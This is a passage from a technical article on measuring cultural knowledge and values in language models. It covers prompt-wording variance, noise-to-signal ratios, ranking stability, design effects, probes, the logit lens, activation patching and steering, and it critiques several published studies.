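variance of the average = σ²_question/N + σ²_wording/V + σ²_question×wording/(N·V) + σ²_repeat/(N·V·R)

The contribution of each source of variation shrinks only when the design samples that source more times, so adding repeats reduces the last term but not the others.

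Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and a pilot finds standard deviations of 0.30 between questions, 0.06 between wordings, 0.15 for the reaction of particular questions to particular wordings, and 0.20 between repeats. The evaluator has 50 questions and can afford 500 requests:

| Plan | Standard error, generalising to similar questions | Standard error, these 50 questions only |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, ten repeats | 0.077 | 0.064 |
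| Ten wordings, one repeat each | 0.048 | 0.022 |

Both plans average out the same amount of sampling noise, because both collect 500 answers. The plan with ten wordings also averages out most of the wording effect. The right-hand column leaves out the variation between questions, so it applies to an instrument such as the cultural map, which always uses the same ten items. The pilot still needs a few repeats to estimate the sampling noise.

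Messing tested this kind of budgeting on 200 MMLU questions. One plan was to add questions first, then wordings once the questions ran out. Asking each question three times in one wording produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as that plan did. At larger budgets, the plan also had about half the error of asking every question once in a single wording. Didenko and colleagues cite a similar calculation by Žatuchin, in which going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

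The best split depends on the test, so a pilot is worth running. On MMLU, which has correct answers, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across Messing's four wordings. Questions about values may well be more sensitive to wording. In Messing's safety test, where other models graded free-text replies, the choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%.

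Open-ended cultural tests should also include the grader as a factor in the design. If graders disagree about which model is better, adding questions won't settle it, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out, but adding graders will help. Running the same grader twice doesn't show whether its scores are good. In a pilot on 20 replies, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) found that a grader gave identical scores both times, so its reliability coefficient would have been a perfect 1.000 whether the scores were good or bad. In the paper's main design, the grader instead scores 210 replies under three wordings of the grading instructions.

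### The noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad applied these ideas to the ten items of the cultural map. They wrote 30 system prompts by combining ten personas, similar to those of Tao and colleagues, with three tones. The standard tone is neutral, the friendly one invites the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one tells it to answer directly and decisively. Each of the 12 models answered every item once under each prompt. Each also answered every item ten times under a single prompt with different seeds, the numbers that fix the random draws in sampling. The study used 4,800 requests in total.

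For each model and item, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (SD across seeds + SD across prompts) / SD between models

where SD is the standard deviation and the denominator describes how far the models' average answers to that item differ from one another. A ratio above 1 means that the combined noise is larger than the typical difference between a model and the rest of the group.

Three of the 120 combinations had too few valid answers. Of the remaining 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1 and 14 were above 2. The median was 0.87. The results for each item were:

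| Item | Median ratio | Highest ratio | Models above 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualities to encourage in children | 0.00 | 2.55 | 25 |
| Respect for authority | 0.42 | 2.80 | 33 |
| Justifiability of homosexuality | 0.57 | 2.77 | 27 |
| Signing a petition | 0.81 | 2.54 | 50 |
| Happiness | 0.87 | 2.49 | 33 |
| Importance of God | 0.95 | 3.16 | 42 |
| Trust | 0.96 | 2.14 | 42 |
| National pride | 1.05 | 1.97 | 64 |
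| Aims for the country | 1.18 | 2.58 | 50 |
| Justifiability of abortion | 1.38 | 5.56 | 55 |

Some smaller models were more stable than larger ones. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten items and GPT-4o-mini's on two, although the researchers tested both in the same way. The ratio for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, never exceeded 1, while Yi-6B's did on nine items. AceGPT-7B had the highest ratio, 5.56, on abortion, but this result deserves little weight because the model gave a valid answer to only 14 of the 40 requests.

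The item about God shows that rewording a survey question for convenience can make it less reliable. AceGPT-7B, a model trained further on Arabic text, had often failed to answer "How important is God in your life?", so Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" instead. With that wording, the item was the least reliable of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45 and a maximum of 7.31. When they went back to the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95. They explain that the rewording had hidden AceGPT's refusals. But one model's own ratio has little influence on a median of twelve, so this can't fully explain the drop unless AceGPT also changed the spread between models, which enters every model's ratio. The rewording probably made other models less stable too.

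Refusals need to be counted separately. Llama 3.1 8B gave no valid answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the 30 prompts, and AceGPT gave none about national pride, so neither has a position on the map. Treating these missing answers as answers with no variation would have made the models look perfectly reliable. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute the gaps to safety training, which is plausible for Llama. However, AceGPT also gave a valid answer about its happiness under only 6 of the 30 prompts. Safety training is unlikely to block that question, so the model may often have failed to reply in the required format. A model that refuses under every prompt may still answer under different settings. For example, Llama answered the question about homosexuality in 3 of the 10 samples at a temperature of 1.

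### How to combine the noise, and what to compare it with

The share of failures depends partly on how the formula combines the two kinds of noise. Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.4 across seeds and 0.9 across prompts, and the SD between models is 1.1. Adding the two noise SDs gives a ratio of (0.4 + 0.9)/1.1 = 1.18, which is a failure because it is above 1. But if the two sources of noise are independent, it is their variances that add. The combined SD is then √(0.4² + 0.9²) = 0.98, and the ratio is 0.90, which is a pass. With the SDs that Nguyen and Ahmad publish, adding variances leaves about 37 of the 117 combinations above 1, or 32% instead of 42%.

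They chose addition because it gives an upper limit on the noise, and they call this conservative. That holds for a model that passes, since its noise must be below the threshold under either rule. But a model that fails under addition might pass under the other rule.

For some models, the formula also counts sampling noise twice. The open-weight models answered the 30 prompts at temperature 0, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini used their default temperature throughout, so their SD across prompts already includes sampling noise. On the petition item, GPT-4o-mini had an SD of 0.52 when the prompt stayed the same and 0.45 when it changed, so sampling alone could explain all of the apparent wording effect. Its published ratio is 1.78, but sampling noise alone would give 0.96. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, ran at deterministic settings, so its SD across seeds was zero on every item and its ratios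 are lower limits. Repeating each of the 30 prompts several times at one temperature would have allowed a fair comparison.

The denominator matters even more. The paper calls it "cultural signal", but it measures the spread between models and includes no human answers. If developers trained all 12 models to give nearly the same answer, the spread would shrink towards zero and the models would fail however steady their answers were. Adding one model with unusual answers would increase the spread and make the other models look more reliable, although their answers had not changed.

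A model can also have a ratio below 1 and still be quite unstable. On homosexuality, the models' answers differed widely (an SD of 2.16 on the ten-point scale), so the median ratio was low. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a ratio of only 0.57, yet it changed its answer from the first prompt under 25 of the other 29 prompts.

An evaluator who wants to know whether a test can distinguish models should divide the shift caused by rewording by the spread between models. To find out which country a model resembles, the evaluator should instead divide by the spread between countries on the same item, which the survey data provide. It would be sensible to report both ratios, since a test can distinguish Yi from GPT-4o but not Norway from Denmark.

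The ratio also describes a single answer, while a model's position on the map is usually an average over several personas. If ten wordings shift the answers independently, averaging over them cuts the wording noise by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Averaging doesn't remove the effect of a tone that all ten share. Nguyen and Ahmad found that changing the tone while keeping the same ten personas moved Mistral-7B's average position by up to 2.41 map units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from a country in the study by Tao and colleagues (2.42). Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models towards self-expression and secular values.

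This is stronger evidence than the ratios are that a single set of coordinates can mislead. Still, the prompts in the three tones aren't perfect paraphrases of each other, because a person might well give a blunter opinion when told to be bold and frank. The study also kept the survey questions and the order of the options unchanged, so it doesn't cover the format changes that Khan and colleagues tested.

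### Stable rankings with unstable scores

Didenko and colleagues reach a more encouraging conclusion, but they tested whether the models' ranking, rather than their scores, stays the same when the conditions change. Their benchmark, GYROval, has 224 short scenarios, each with two defensible options. Half concern sacred versus secular values, and the other half concern obedience versus emancipation. A model's score is the share of its choices that are secular or emancipative.

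Each scenario belongs to one of seven themes, such as family or work, and puts the model in one of four roles: advising, acting as an agent, choosing on someone's behalf, or judging someone else's behaviour. Twenty models answered in English at temperature 0. Eleven of them also answered in Russian and at the temperature their developers recommend.

The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all conditions put the models in the same order. With m conditions, random rankings give an average W of 1/m, so a W of 0.5 equals the chance average for two languages but is well above the chance average of about 0.14 for seven themes.

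| Condition varied | Rankings compared | Models | Average W by chance | W, obedience–emancipation | W, sacred–secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.740 | 0.510 |
| Theme | 7 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.651 | 0.497 |
| Language | 2 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.951 | 0.895 |
| Temperature | 2 | 11 | 0.50 | 0.983 | 0.994 |

All eight values of W are clearly better than chance, but agreement can be better than chance and still be weak. The formula (mW − 1)/(m − 1) converts W into the average rank correlation between two conditions. For sacred and secular values, the average correlation between roles is only 0.35. Some disagreement is inevitable because each role has its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimated that even perfectly stable models would reach only 0.56, so the observed correlation is 62% of the possible maximum.

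Models at the top and bottom of the ranking moved the least when the role changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in all four roles on both sets of values. In the middle of the ranking, a change of role moved T-Lite from 19th place to 4th on emancipative values and gpt-oss-120b from 4th to 18th on secular values.

The scores varied a lot with the model's role and the scenario's theme. Models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting as agents and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour, a difference of 22 percentage points. The difference between science and family scenarios was 21 points. Some of this variation may come from the scenarios themselves, since each appears in only one role and one theme. It may also be reasonable for a model to be more cautious when acting for a user than when judging a stranger, so not all of the shift is measurement error.

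The main weakness is that the options appear in a fixed order, usually with the secular or emancipative one second. A model's tendency to choose the second option would persist across roles, themes, languages and temperatures, which could make the rankings look more stable without reflecting any values. Only a rerun with the options in both orders can show how much of the agreement is due to this tendency.

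GYROval also uses one prompt template throughout, so its results don't show the effect of paraphrasing. Didenko and colleagues cite earlier work with mixed results. In a 2024 study by Moran Mizrahi and colleagues, Kendall's W for model rankings across paraphrased prompts was below 0.55 on 10 of 25 tasks, and some pairs of paraphrases produced partly opposite rankings. In tests of the PromptEval method on 100 templates for MMLU, the gap between the best and worst template averaged about 10 percentage points within a subject, but the ranking over all subjects hardly changed. Neither study tested cultural values, so cultural evaluators can't assume that rankings will stay the same when prompts are reworded.

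### Why repeated answers don't count as new evidence

Seventeen of the 20 models answered each GYROval scenario 30 times. The released files have 225 rows, one of them a duplicate, which gives 6,750 answers for each of these models. But nearly all the repeated answers are identical, so the number of independent observations is far smaller.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which repetition within groups inflates the apparent sample size:

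design effect = 1 + r(n − 1)

Here n is the number of answers per scenario, and r is the correlation between answers to the same scenario. As r rises from 0 to 1, the design effect grows from 1, where every answer counts in full, to n, where repeated answers add no information. In GYROval, n was 30 and the median r was 0.985, which gives a design effect of 1 + 0.985 × 29 = 29.6. Dividing the 6,750 answers by 29.6 gives an effective sample size of about 228. Treating all 6,750 as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

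Mistaking repeated answers for separate observations can reverse a conclusion. Didenko and colleagues compared each of the 11 models' English and Russian answers on both sets of values, a total of 22 comparisons. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, they found 12 significant differences, 11 of which remained after correction for multiple testing. When they averaged the repeats in the same data and compared scenarios, they found only two significant differences, about as many as chance would produce, and neither remained significant after correction. A claim about how language affects a model's values in general requires the comparison by scenario, because the benchmark's scenarios represent many others that the researchers could have written.

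At higher temperatures, repeated answers vary more, so each one adds more information. With r at 0.3, the same 6,750 answers would be equivalent to about 700 independent ones. But the number of scenarios still limits what a study can detect. Didenko and colleagues cite a published power calculation in which detecting a difference of 3 percentage points typically takes about 1,000 questions, over four times as many as GYROval has.

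The same reasoning applies to paraphrases. Thirty system prompts and ten items yield 300 answers, but these answers are not independent, because many share a prompt or an item. The mixed-effects model accounts for this by giving prompts and items their own variances.

### Reporting a range

A report should give the average result over all wordings, the standard deviation between wordings, and the lowest and highest values. It should give the number of wordings alongside the range, because 30 wordings will usually produce a wider range than five. For the cultural map, listing the nearest country under each wording also helps, because "closest to Finland under 9 of 30 prompts" is more informative than a single point next to Finland. The report should also include refusal rates for each item and wording.

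Nguyen and Ahmad recommend leaving out items with a ratio above 1 when drawing conclusions about culture. In their data, this would remove a median of four of the ten items per model. But the removed items would differ between models, so the models' positions would no longer be comparable. Keeping all ten items and showing the wider uncertainty avoids this problem.

To compare two models, the evaluator should give both the same wordings and calculate the difference between their scores under each one. Suppose model A scores 0.50, 0.62 and 0.71 under three wordings, and model B scores 0.44, 0.55 and 0.66. Their ranges overlap heavily, but A is ahead by 0.05 to 0.07 every time. Shifts common to both models cancel out, so the ranking can stay the same while the scores change. These shifts don't cancel when the evaluator compares a model with a country's residents, because the residents answered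 one fixed questionnaire. If the residents' score is 0.60, model A is below it under one wording and above it under the other two.

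## Comparing what a model's hidden states contain with what it says

Rewording a question about Finnish customs shows how stable a poor answer is, but not whether the model lacks the knowledge or fails to use it. To find out, an evaluator can check whether the hidden states contain the information missing from the model's answers. The comparison is fair only if the hidden-state test and the question cover the same piece of knowledge, which is hard to arrange.

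### How to train a probe

To test whether a model's hidden states distinguish ten mythologies, an evaluator can collect names of gods and heroes from each one, run every name through the model and save the hidden states at each layer. If a name has several tokens, the evaluator can average their hidden states. The text must not mention the culture, because a probe trained on the hidden states could then succeed by detecting a word such as "Finnish".

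For each layer, the evaluator fits a linear classifier, which gives each culture c a score

score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the hidden state. The classifier predicts the culture with the highest score. Fitting sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c, and leaves the language model unchanged. A more flexible classifier might be more accurate, but it could also learn to work out the answer by itself, so its success would be weaker evidence about the model.

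A hidden state contains so many numbers that a classifier can fit a few hundred training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones. So its accuracy is informative only when measured on items left out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, the evaluator splits the items into five parts, trains the classifier on four and tests it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been used for testing once.

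When data is divided into training and test sets, related items should stay in the same set. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, trained probes to predict whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They held out all the examples with a given logical structure together, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a structure from training. They also chose the layer using only the training data, because picking the best of several dozen layers by test accuracy inflates the result. Choosing the layer this way changed the score by at most 0.001 in their data, but it may matter more with fewer examples.

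The evaluator then needs two baselines. The first is the same probe retrained on shuffled culture labels, which should have an accuracy of about 10% with ten equally common cultures. The second is a classifier trained only on spelling, for example on sequences of two to four letters. "Väinämöinen" looks Finnish even to someone who has never heard of him, so the probe must be more accurate than the spelling classifier to suggest that the hidden states contain more than the name's spelling.

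Even a good probe may be unable to reach high accuracy. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) trained probes to predict which of 22 countries a statement about a cultural practice described. Their accuracy was modest, though far above the 4.5% expected by chance. A perfect score was impossible because many of the practices exist in several countries.

### The logit lens

A second technique, the logit lens, needs no training. A model normally converts only the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's hidden state, which gives a provisional prediction. With the prompt "The Finnish god of thunder is", an evaluator can find the layer at which the first token of "Ukko" becomes the most probable next token.

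The lens can miss information because the earlier layers were not trained for this conversion. It is therefore better for comparing the layers at which different answers emerge than for estimating each answer's probability at a given layer. It also covers only the next token, and many names are several tokens long.

### Ten mythologies in 18 models

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) used both techniques to find where cultural knowledge gets lost. They took 27 roles, such as the sun god and the divine smith, from the folklorist Stith Thompson's index of folk motifs and recorded the figure matching each role in ten traditions: Greek, Roman, Norse, Finnish, Ukrainian, Indian, Egyptian, Chinese, Japanese and Mesopotamian. They then tested 18 open models with 1.2 to 34 billion parameters.

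| Test | Information supplied | Required answer | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling baseline | The letters of the name | The culture | 0.60 |
| Probe | Hidden states for the name | The culture | 0.79 |
| Multiple choice | Culture, role and ten names | The right name | 0.67 |
| Free generation | Culture and role | The right name | 0.26 |

The probe score is for each model's best layer. In the multiple-choice test, the ten options were figures who fill the same role, one from each of the ten cultures, and the researchers scored the token probabilities over five wordings and three option orders. For free generation in English, a model had to give the right name under at least three of five wordings. The probes for 17 models did significantly better than the spelling baseline. The exception was Gemma 4 E2B, one of the smaller models.

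The researchers also sorted every combination of role and culture into four groups, separately for each model:

| | Model writes the right name | Model writes a wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Probe identifies the culture | Preserved: 5–24% | Decoding-suppressed: 51–76%, mean 65% |
| Probe fails | Surface luck: up to 6% | Representationally flat: 10–33%, mean 18% |

The decoding-suppressed group was the largest in every model. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the hidden states preserve the distinctions between cultures and that the models lose them when turning those states into words. If so, further training on texts from neglected cultures would do little to correct most of the errors, and developers should concentrate on improving the output, for instance by having the model look names up.

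These shares don't quite match the accuracy figures. The two groups with wrong names together average 83%, which leaves 17% for right answers, but the mean accuracy of free generation is 26%. The researchers rescored the answers, so the shares may come from the earlier scoring. Even if all the extra right answers came from the decoding-suppressed group, that group would still average 56%.

### Recognising a name is easier than recalling it

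The figures 0.79 and 0.26 measure performance on two different tasks. The probe is given the name and has to identify the culture, whereas the model has to supply the name. Many people could guess that Ilmarinen is Finnish but could not name the divine smith of Finnish mythology.

The probe doesn't test whether the model links the name with its role. The researchers gave the model a sentence of the form "[name] embodies the role of [description]" but used only the hidden states of the name. In these models, a token's hidden states depend only on that token and the text before it, so the description can't affect the name's hidden states.

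Chelombitko and colleagues added the multiple-choice test to make the tasks comparable, and it has the same 10% chance level as the probe. But all ten options fill the same role, so a model can answer a question about Finland just by recognising which name is Finnish. The drop from 0.67 to 0.26 therefore also involves a change from recognising a name to recalling one, and it is not evidence that the model had found the right name and then suppressed it.

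The logit lens offers a more direct test of suppression. If the middle layers contained the right name and later layers replaced it, the name should become the leading candidate and then disappear. In all 18 models, the first token of the right name led for at least 5% of items only in the last 12% of the layers. In most models, it never led for as many as 25% of items. There is no sign that names appear early and then get lost, though the lens could have missed them. Copying hidden states between prompts (activation patching) had the greatest effect on which culture's name the model preferred when it was done in the last quarter of the layers.

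Models show a similar difference between recognition and recall on ordinary facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Reversed questions like the second were harder than direct ones when models had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose from a list.

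Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to that point. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they could not recall 25–33% of them. Across the study, reasoning helped models recall 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly.

The same approach would suit the mythology questions because it needs only the models' outputs. Chelombitko and colleagues switched off reasoning in the Qwen 3.6 models, so those models may be able to recall more names than they did in the test. "Recognised but not recalled" describes the findings better than "represented but not decoded". Failing to recall a name still matters to a user who wants it, but it is weaker evidence about where in the model the problem lies.

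### The probe is not a ceiling on knowledge

Gemma 4 31B scored 0.95 on multiple choice but only 0.69 on the probe, a linear classifier applied to the name's hidden states. Four other models also did better on multiple choice than on the probe. A model's later calculations can evidently use information about the name that the probe fails to extract.

Part of the problem was the small amount of training data, about 216 names per fold. For Gemma 4 31B, accuracy rose from 0.46 with a quarter of the training data to 0.62 with three quarters and 0.69 with all of it, so a larger set of names would probably have raised it further.

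Repeated names are another problem. Kalma fills three of the Finnish roles, and 12 of the 27 Norse entries share a name with another Norse entry. Because the name always opens the sentence, repeated names have identical hidden states. The paper describes folds balanced by culture but mentions no rule for keeping copies of a name in the same fold. The same hidden state could therefore appear in both the training and test data, which would raise the probe's accuracy.

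Other names lower the score, because Apollo, Prometheus, Orpheus, Semele and Deucalion each appear as both Greek and Roman, and the probe can't get both entries right. The spelling baseline has the same two problems, so the probe's average lead of 0.19 over it is more informative than the 0.79. Much of the remaining signal may also come from the tokens rather than from anything the model computes, since most probes already scored at least 0.5 before the first layer.

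### What the wrong answers show

According to the paper, wrong freely written answers tended to be refusals, hedges or other figures from the right tradition. When a model failed under all five wordings, its five answers agreed on the first word only 1.1% of the time. These answers offer little support for the abstract's description of models replacing names from smaller traditions with those of dominant ones, such as Greek mythology.

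The main evidence for replacement comes from the multiple-choice questions about Rome, where models chose the Greek figure for the same role in 49% of their errors. But for five of the 27 roles, the Greek and Roman figures have the same name. Unless the researchers removed the duplicates, a model could choose "Apollo" and be marked wrong because it was the Greek Apollo. An average model made about 11 errors on Rome and chose the Greek figure in about five of them. Choosing at random between identical names would produce two or three of those five.

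The answer key also makes recall look worse than it is. It describes one role as the thunder god's weapon and gives Zeus as the Greek answer, although the main text calls the same role "the supreme sky god". For the theft of fire in Egyptian mythology, the key gives "Prometheus-equivalent" and notes that no such story exists. The researchers excluded four missing figures from the scoring, but not this one, so a model that correctly said there was no such myth would fail. Vague roles, such as a man's transformation into a bird, almost never produced the expected name. These faults affect free generation but not the probe, though they can't explain the whole gap between the two.

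### Errors depend on the language of the prompt

Chelombitko and colleagues also asked the questions in a living language associated with each mythology, such as Italian for Rome and Arabic for Egypt, but kept the Mesopotamian questions in English. For each model, they correlated success under one wording with success under another. The correlation averaged 0.57 between wordings in the same language and 0.29 between wordings in different languages, so models tended to fail on different names in different languages.

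Prompting a model in two languages can recover names that it misses in one. Twelve models gave the right name at least once for 45% of items when prompted with ten English wordings, and for 50% when prompted with five English wordings and five in the local language.

The researchers conclude that the prompt's language determines which part of the stored knowledge reaches the output. Poor command of a language is another possible explanation, because a model that can't read Finnish would fail all the Finnish wordings together, which would raise the correlation within that language and widen the gap between 0.57 and 0.29. The researchers reject this explanation, citing the same rise in correlation. The gap was largest (0.44) in the small Qwen2.5-1.5B and among the smallest (0.19) in Tiny Aya Global, a model built for many languages. Since even that model had a gap, language skill probably explains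 only part of it. Translation faults may explain some more, because a language model helped produce the prompts in seven of the nine languages, and native speakers haven't yet reviewed them.

### Check the answer probabilities first

Information that seems hidden may be visible in the model's output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a valid conclusion gets a higher score than an invalid one, so 0.5 is random and 1 is perfect.

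The researchers then measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" on each question. This margin had an AUC of 0.89 without a probe. The model favoured "yes" more when the conclusion was valid, but its general bias towards "yes" was so strong that the difference never changed the answer. Requiring a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than the margin's.

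When the models wrote their own conclusions, the evidence for hidden knowledge was even weaker. A classifier using ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. Villuri and colleagues tested only English logic and maze problems on models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to questions about culture. But a model that calls every custom acceptable could have the same problem, and an evaluator can check for it without training a probe.

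### Probing a model's values

A probe for values can't use correct answers as labels, because there are none. This makes agreement between hidden states and outputs harder to interpret. Didenko and colleagues examined four open models on 120 scenarios from GYROval, their benchmark of secular and emancipative values. They chose 60 scenarios for each set of values, aiming for those on which the models disagreed most, and trained a separate probe for each model and set of values. They then took the difference between a model's average hidden states for the two kinds of response and added it to the model's hidden states during a new run. They call this patching, although it is closer to what other researchers call steering.

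| Model | Values | Probe accuracy (%) | Always guessing the commoner label (%) | Choices changed by the added direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Emancipative | 96.7 | 90.0 | 66.7 |
| | Secular | 93.3 | 63.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Emancipative | 68.3 | 51.7 | 76.0 |
| | Secular | 71.7 | 55.0 | 100.0 |
| A-vibe | Emancipative | 78.3 | 55.0 | 88.0 |
| | Secular | 71.7 | 51.7 | 96.0 |
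| T-lite | Emancipative | 95.0 | 63.3 | 90.9 |
| | Secular | 93.3 | 53.3 | 76.0 |

The internal and output measures agreed here. All eight probes beat the simple guess, and adding the direction changed at least half of the choices in every case. Gemma's 96.7% beat always guessing "emancipative" by only four of the 60 scenarios.

Much of the agreement between the probes and the model's choices follows from the design. The paper says that the probes recover "axis labels", but each probe covered only one axis, so its labels must have varied within that axis. They appear to have been the model's own choices, and any working probe trained to predict those choices will agree with them. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), probes trained to predict the model's answer were often more than 90% accurate, and were more accurate than probes trained to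 predict the correct answer.

Another possible explanation is that the probes detected a tendency to choose the second option, since GYROval's fixed option order usually put the secular or emancipative option there. Didenko and colleagues also picked each probe's layer by its cross-validated accuracy, which makes the scores somewhat too high. They had set aside 40 control scenarios on which the models agreed, but never extracted hidden states for them.

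If adding a direction to a model's hidden states changes its choices, that is weak evidence that the direction represents values, because any large enough disturbance might change them. In one test, the researchers added T-lite's direction for secular values to Qwen3-8B. This reversed all nine choices on which the two models had disagreed, even though the added direction was almost unrelated to Qwen3-8B's own direction for secular values (a cosine similarity of 0.006, where 1 means the same direction). Adding a random direction of the same length would show how many choices change regardless of what the direction represents.

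Chetvergov and colleagues used better controls when they probed for values. They chose the layer on separate validation data and compared the probes with ones trained on shuffled labels. They also recorded hidden states at the end of the prompt and after the answer had begun. In instruction-tuned models, the median accuracy for predicting a choice between two responses rose from 0.725 before the answer to 0.772 after it had begun. When one of the options was the model's own earlier answer, the median rose from 0.500, which is chance, to 0.635. Hidden states recorded after an answer has begun contain some of that answer, so only the figures from before the answer are evidence about what led to it.

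Their probes for choices did not carry over to new kinds of scenario. When the researchers trained them on one collection of dilemmas and tested them on another, the typical score was 0.121 below the shuffled-label baseline. Their probes for ratings transferred well. Anyone evaluating cultural sensitivity should test probes across topics in the same way before claiming to have found a general representation of values.

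### Choosing between output-only and internal evaluation

| Evaluation | Access needed | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | An account with the provider | What a user receives | A failure of recall or format can look like missing knowledge |
| Answer probabilities | Token probabilities from the provider, or the weights | Preferences that the final answer hides | The options may give the answer away |
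| Logit lens | The weights | The layer at which an answer becomes the leading candidate | Earlier layers may hold the answer in another form |
| Probe | The weights and labelled examples | Information that a simple classifier can extract | Spelling, repeated items or the model's own answer may explain the accuracy |
| Altered hidden states | The weights and control of the model's calculations | That changing the states changes the answer | Any large disturbance might have the same effect |

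Written answers are enough for comparing products, since users never see the hidden states. Internal evaluation helps to explain a failure or decide how to fix it, but even then it's sensible to start with the outputs. If a model gives the right name after reasoning, in another language or with a hint, then it can retrieve the name. This test also works on commercial models.

To support the stronger claim that a model retrieves a name internally but then fails to output it, the evaluator should record the hidden state at the end of the question, before any answer. The probe should be tested on roles and names absent from its training data, and it should predict the missing name from that hidden state better than the model's answer probabilities do.

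## Testing which neurons, activations and attention patterns a model uses

A probe can find information in a hidden state that the model never uses. Suppose a probe detects, from the state at the end of a question about God, that the respondent lives in Jordan. The later layers might or might not use that information to choose an answer, and the probe would be equally accurate either way. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, which itself uses probes, describes the evidence from probes, attention maps and neuron analyses as correlational. To find out whether the model uses the information, an evaluator has to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

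### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, used it to find the layers at which Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, adapts an answer to a country. One type of question asks which name is common "here" and offers an American name and a local one. For Russia, the prompts are in Russian, but in English the procedure would be:

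1. Run the source prompt, "I live in Russia. A common name here is (A) George, (B) Sergey. Answer:", and save the last token's hidden state after every layer.
2. Run the target prompt, which leaves out the first sentence and labels the options 1 and 2. Suppose the model answers "1", for George.
3. Run the target prompt again, but after one chosen layer replace the last token's hidden state with the one saved from the source prompt at that layer. The remaining layers continue from the replacement.
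4. Record the probabilities of "1", "2" and "B".
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every layer.

The prompts differ only in their labels and in the sentence that signals the culture. The different labels help show what the copied state contained. If the model now answers "B", the state already contained the source prompt's finished answer. If it answers "2", the state pushed the model towards the Russian name, but the model took the label from the target prompt.

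Replacing the state in an early layer made little difference, because attention in the later layers could still draw on the target prompt. Replacing it in one of the last layers made the model almost always give the source prompt's answer. In the layers between, the probability of "2" rose sharply at about layer 23 and fell again at about layer 30. A weaker effect appeared at the same layers when the target prompt was in English and the source prompt was its translation, with no country named. This suggests that a stated country and the prompt's language influence the answer at a similar stage. The layer numbers apply only to this model.

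The experiment does not show what the copied state represents. It could be "this person lives in Russia", "Sergey" or "the second option", because each would produce the answer "2". Reversing the options in one of the prompts would show whether the state represents position. Copying the state from a question about names into one about cities would show whether it represents the culture or a particular answer. A source prompt beginning "My house number is 14" would serve as a placebo, as in the tests of cultural cues.

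### The gap between a stated country and a language

Veselovsky and colleagues wanted to explain a difference in behaviour that they call the explicit–implicit localization gap. They gave seven models questions with an American answer and a local one, covering Turkish, Russian, French, Bengali and English. The gap is

P(local answer, asked in English with "I live in …") − P(local answer, asked in the local language with no country named)

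The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and was larger in smaller models. For Gemma 2, it averaged 35 points with 9 billion parameters and 22 with 27 billion. For Llama 3.1, it averaged 37 points with 8 billion and 20 with 70 billion. Putting one local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the question removed much of the gap.

The formula changes both the country cue and the language of the question, so the largest gap, 68 points for Aya 8B in Bengali, may partly reflect the model's poor Bengali. Comparing prompts with and without the country in the same language would avoid this problem. GPT-4o's gap also includes refusals. When the prompt gave no country, it declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities and 32% of those about names, which may be reasonable for questions about "here".

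### Steering towards a country

Veselovsky and colleagues also steered the model, as Didenko and colleagues did in their tests of values. They calculated the direction v at a given layer by averaging the last token's hidden states over prompts that state the country, and subtracting the average over the same prompts without it. They then replaced each new token's hidden state h with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model the other way.

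The table shows how often Gemma 2 9B chose the local answer. The last column is the improvement from steering divided by the improvement from stating the country.

| Questions | Language only (%) | Steered (%) | Country stated (%) | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 79.7 | 100.0 | 65 |
| Names | 60.7 | 73.7 | 90.9 | 43 |
| Questions written by o1-preview | 55.7 | 60.6 | 78.6 | 21 |
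| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 16 |

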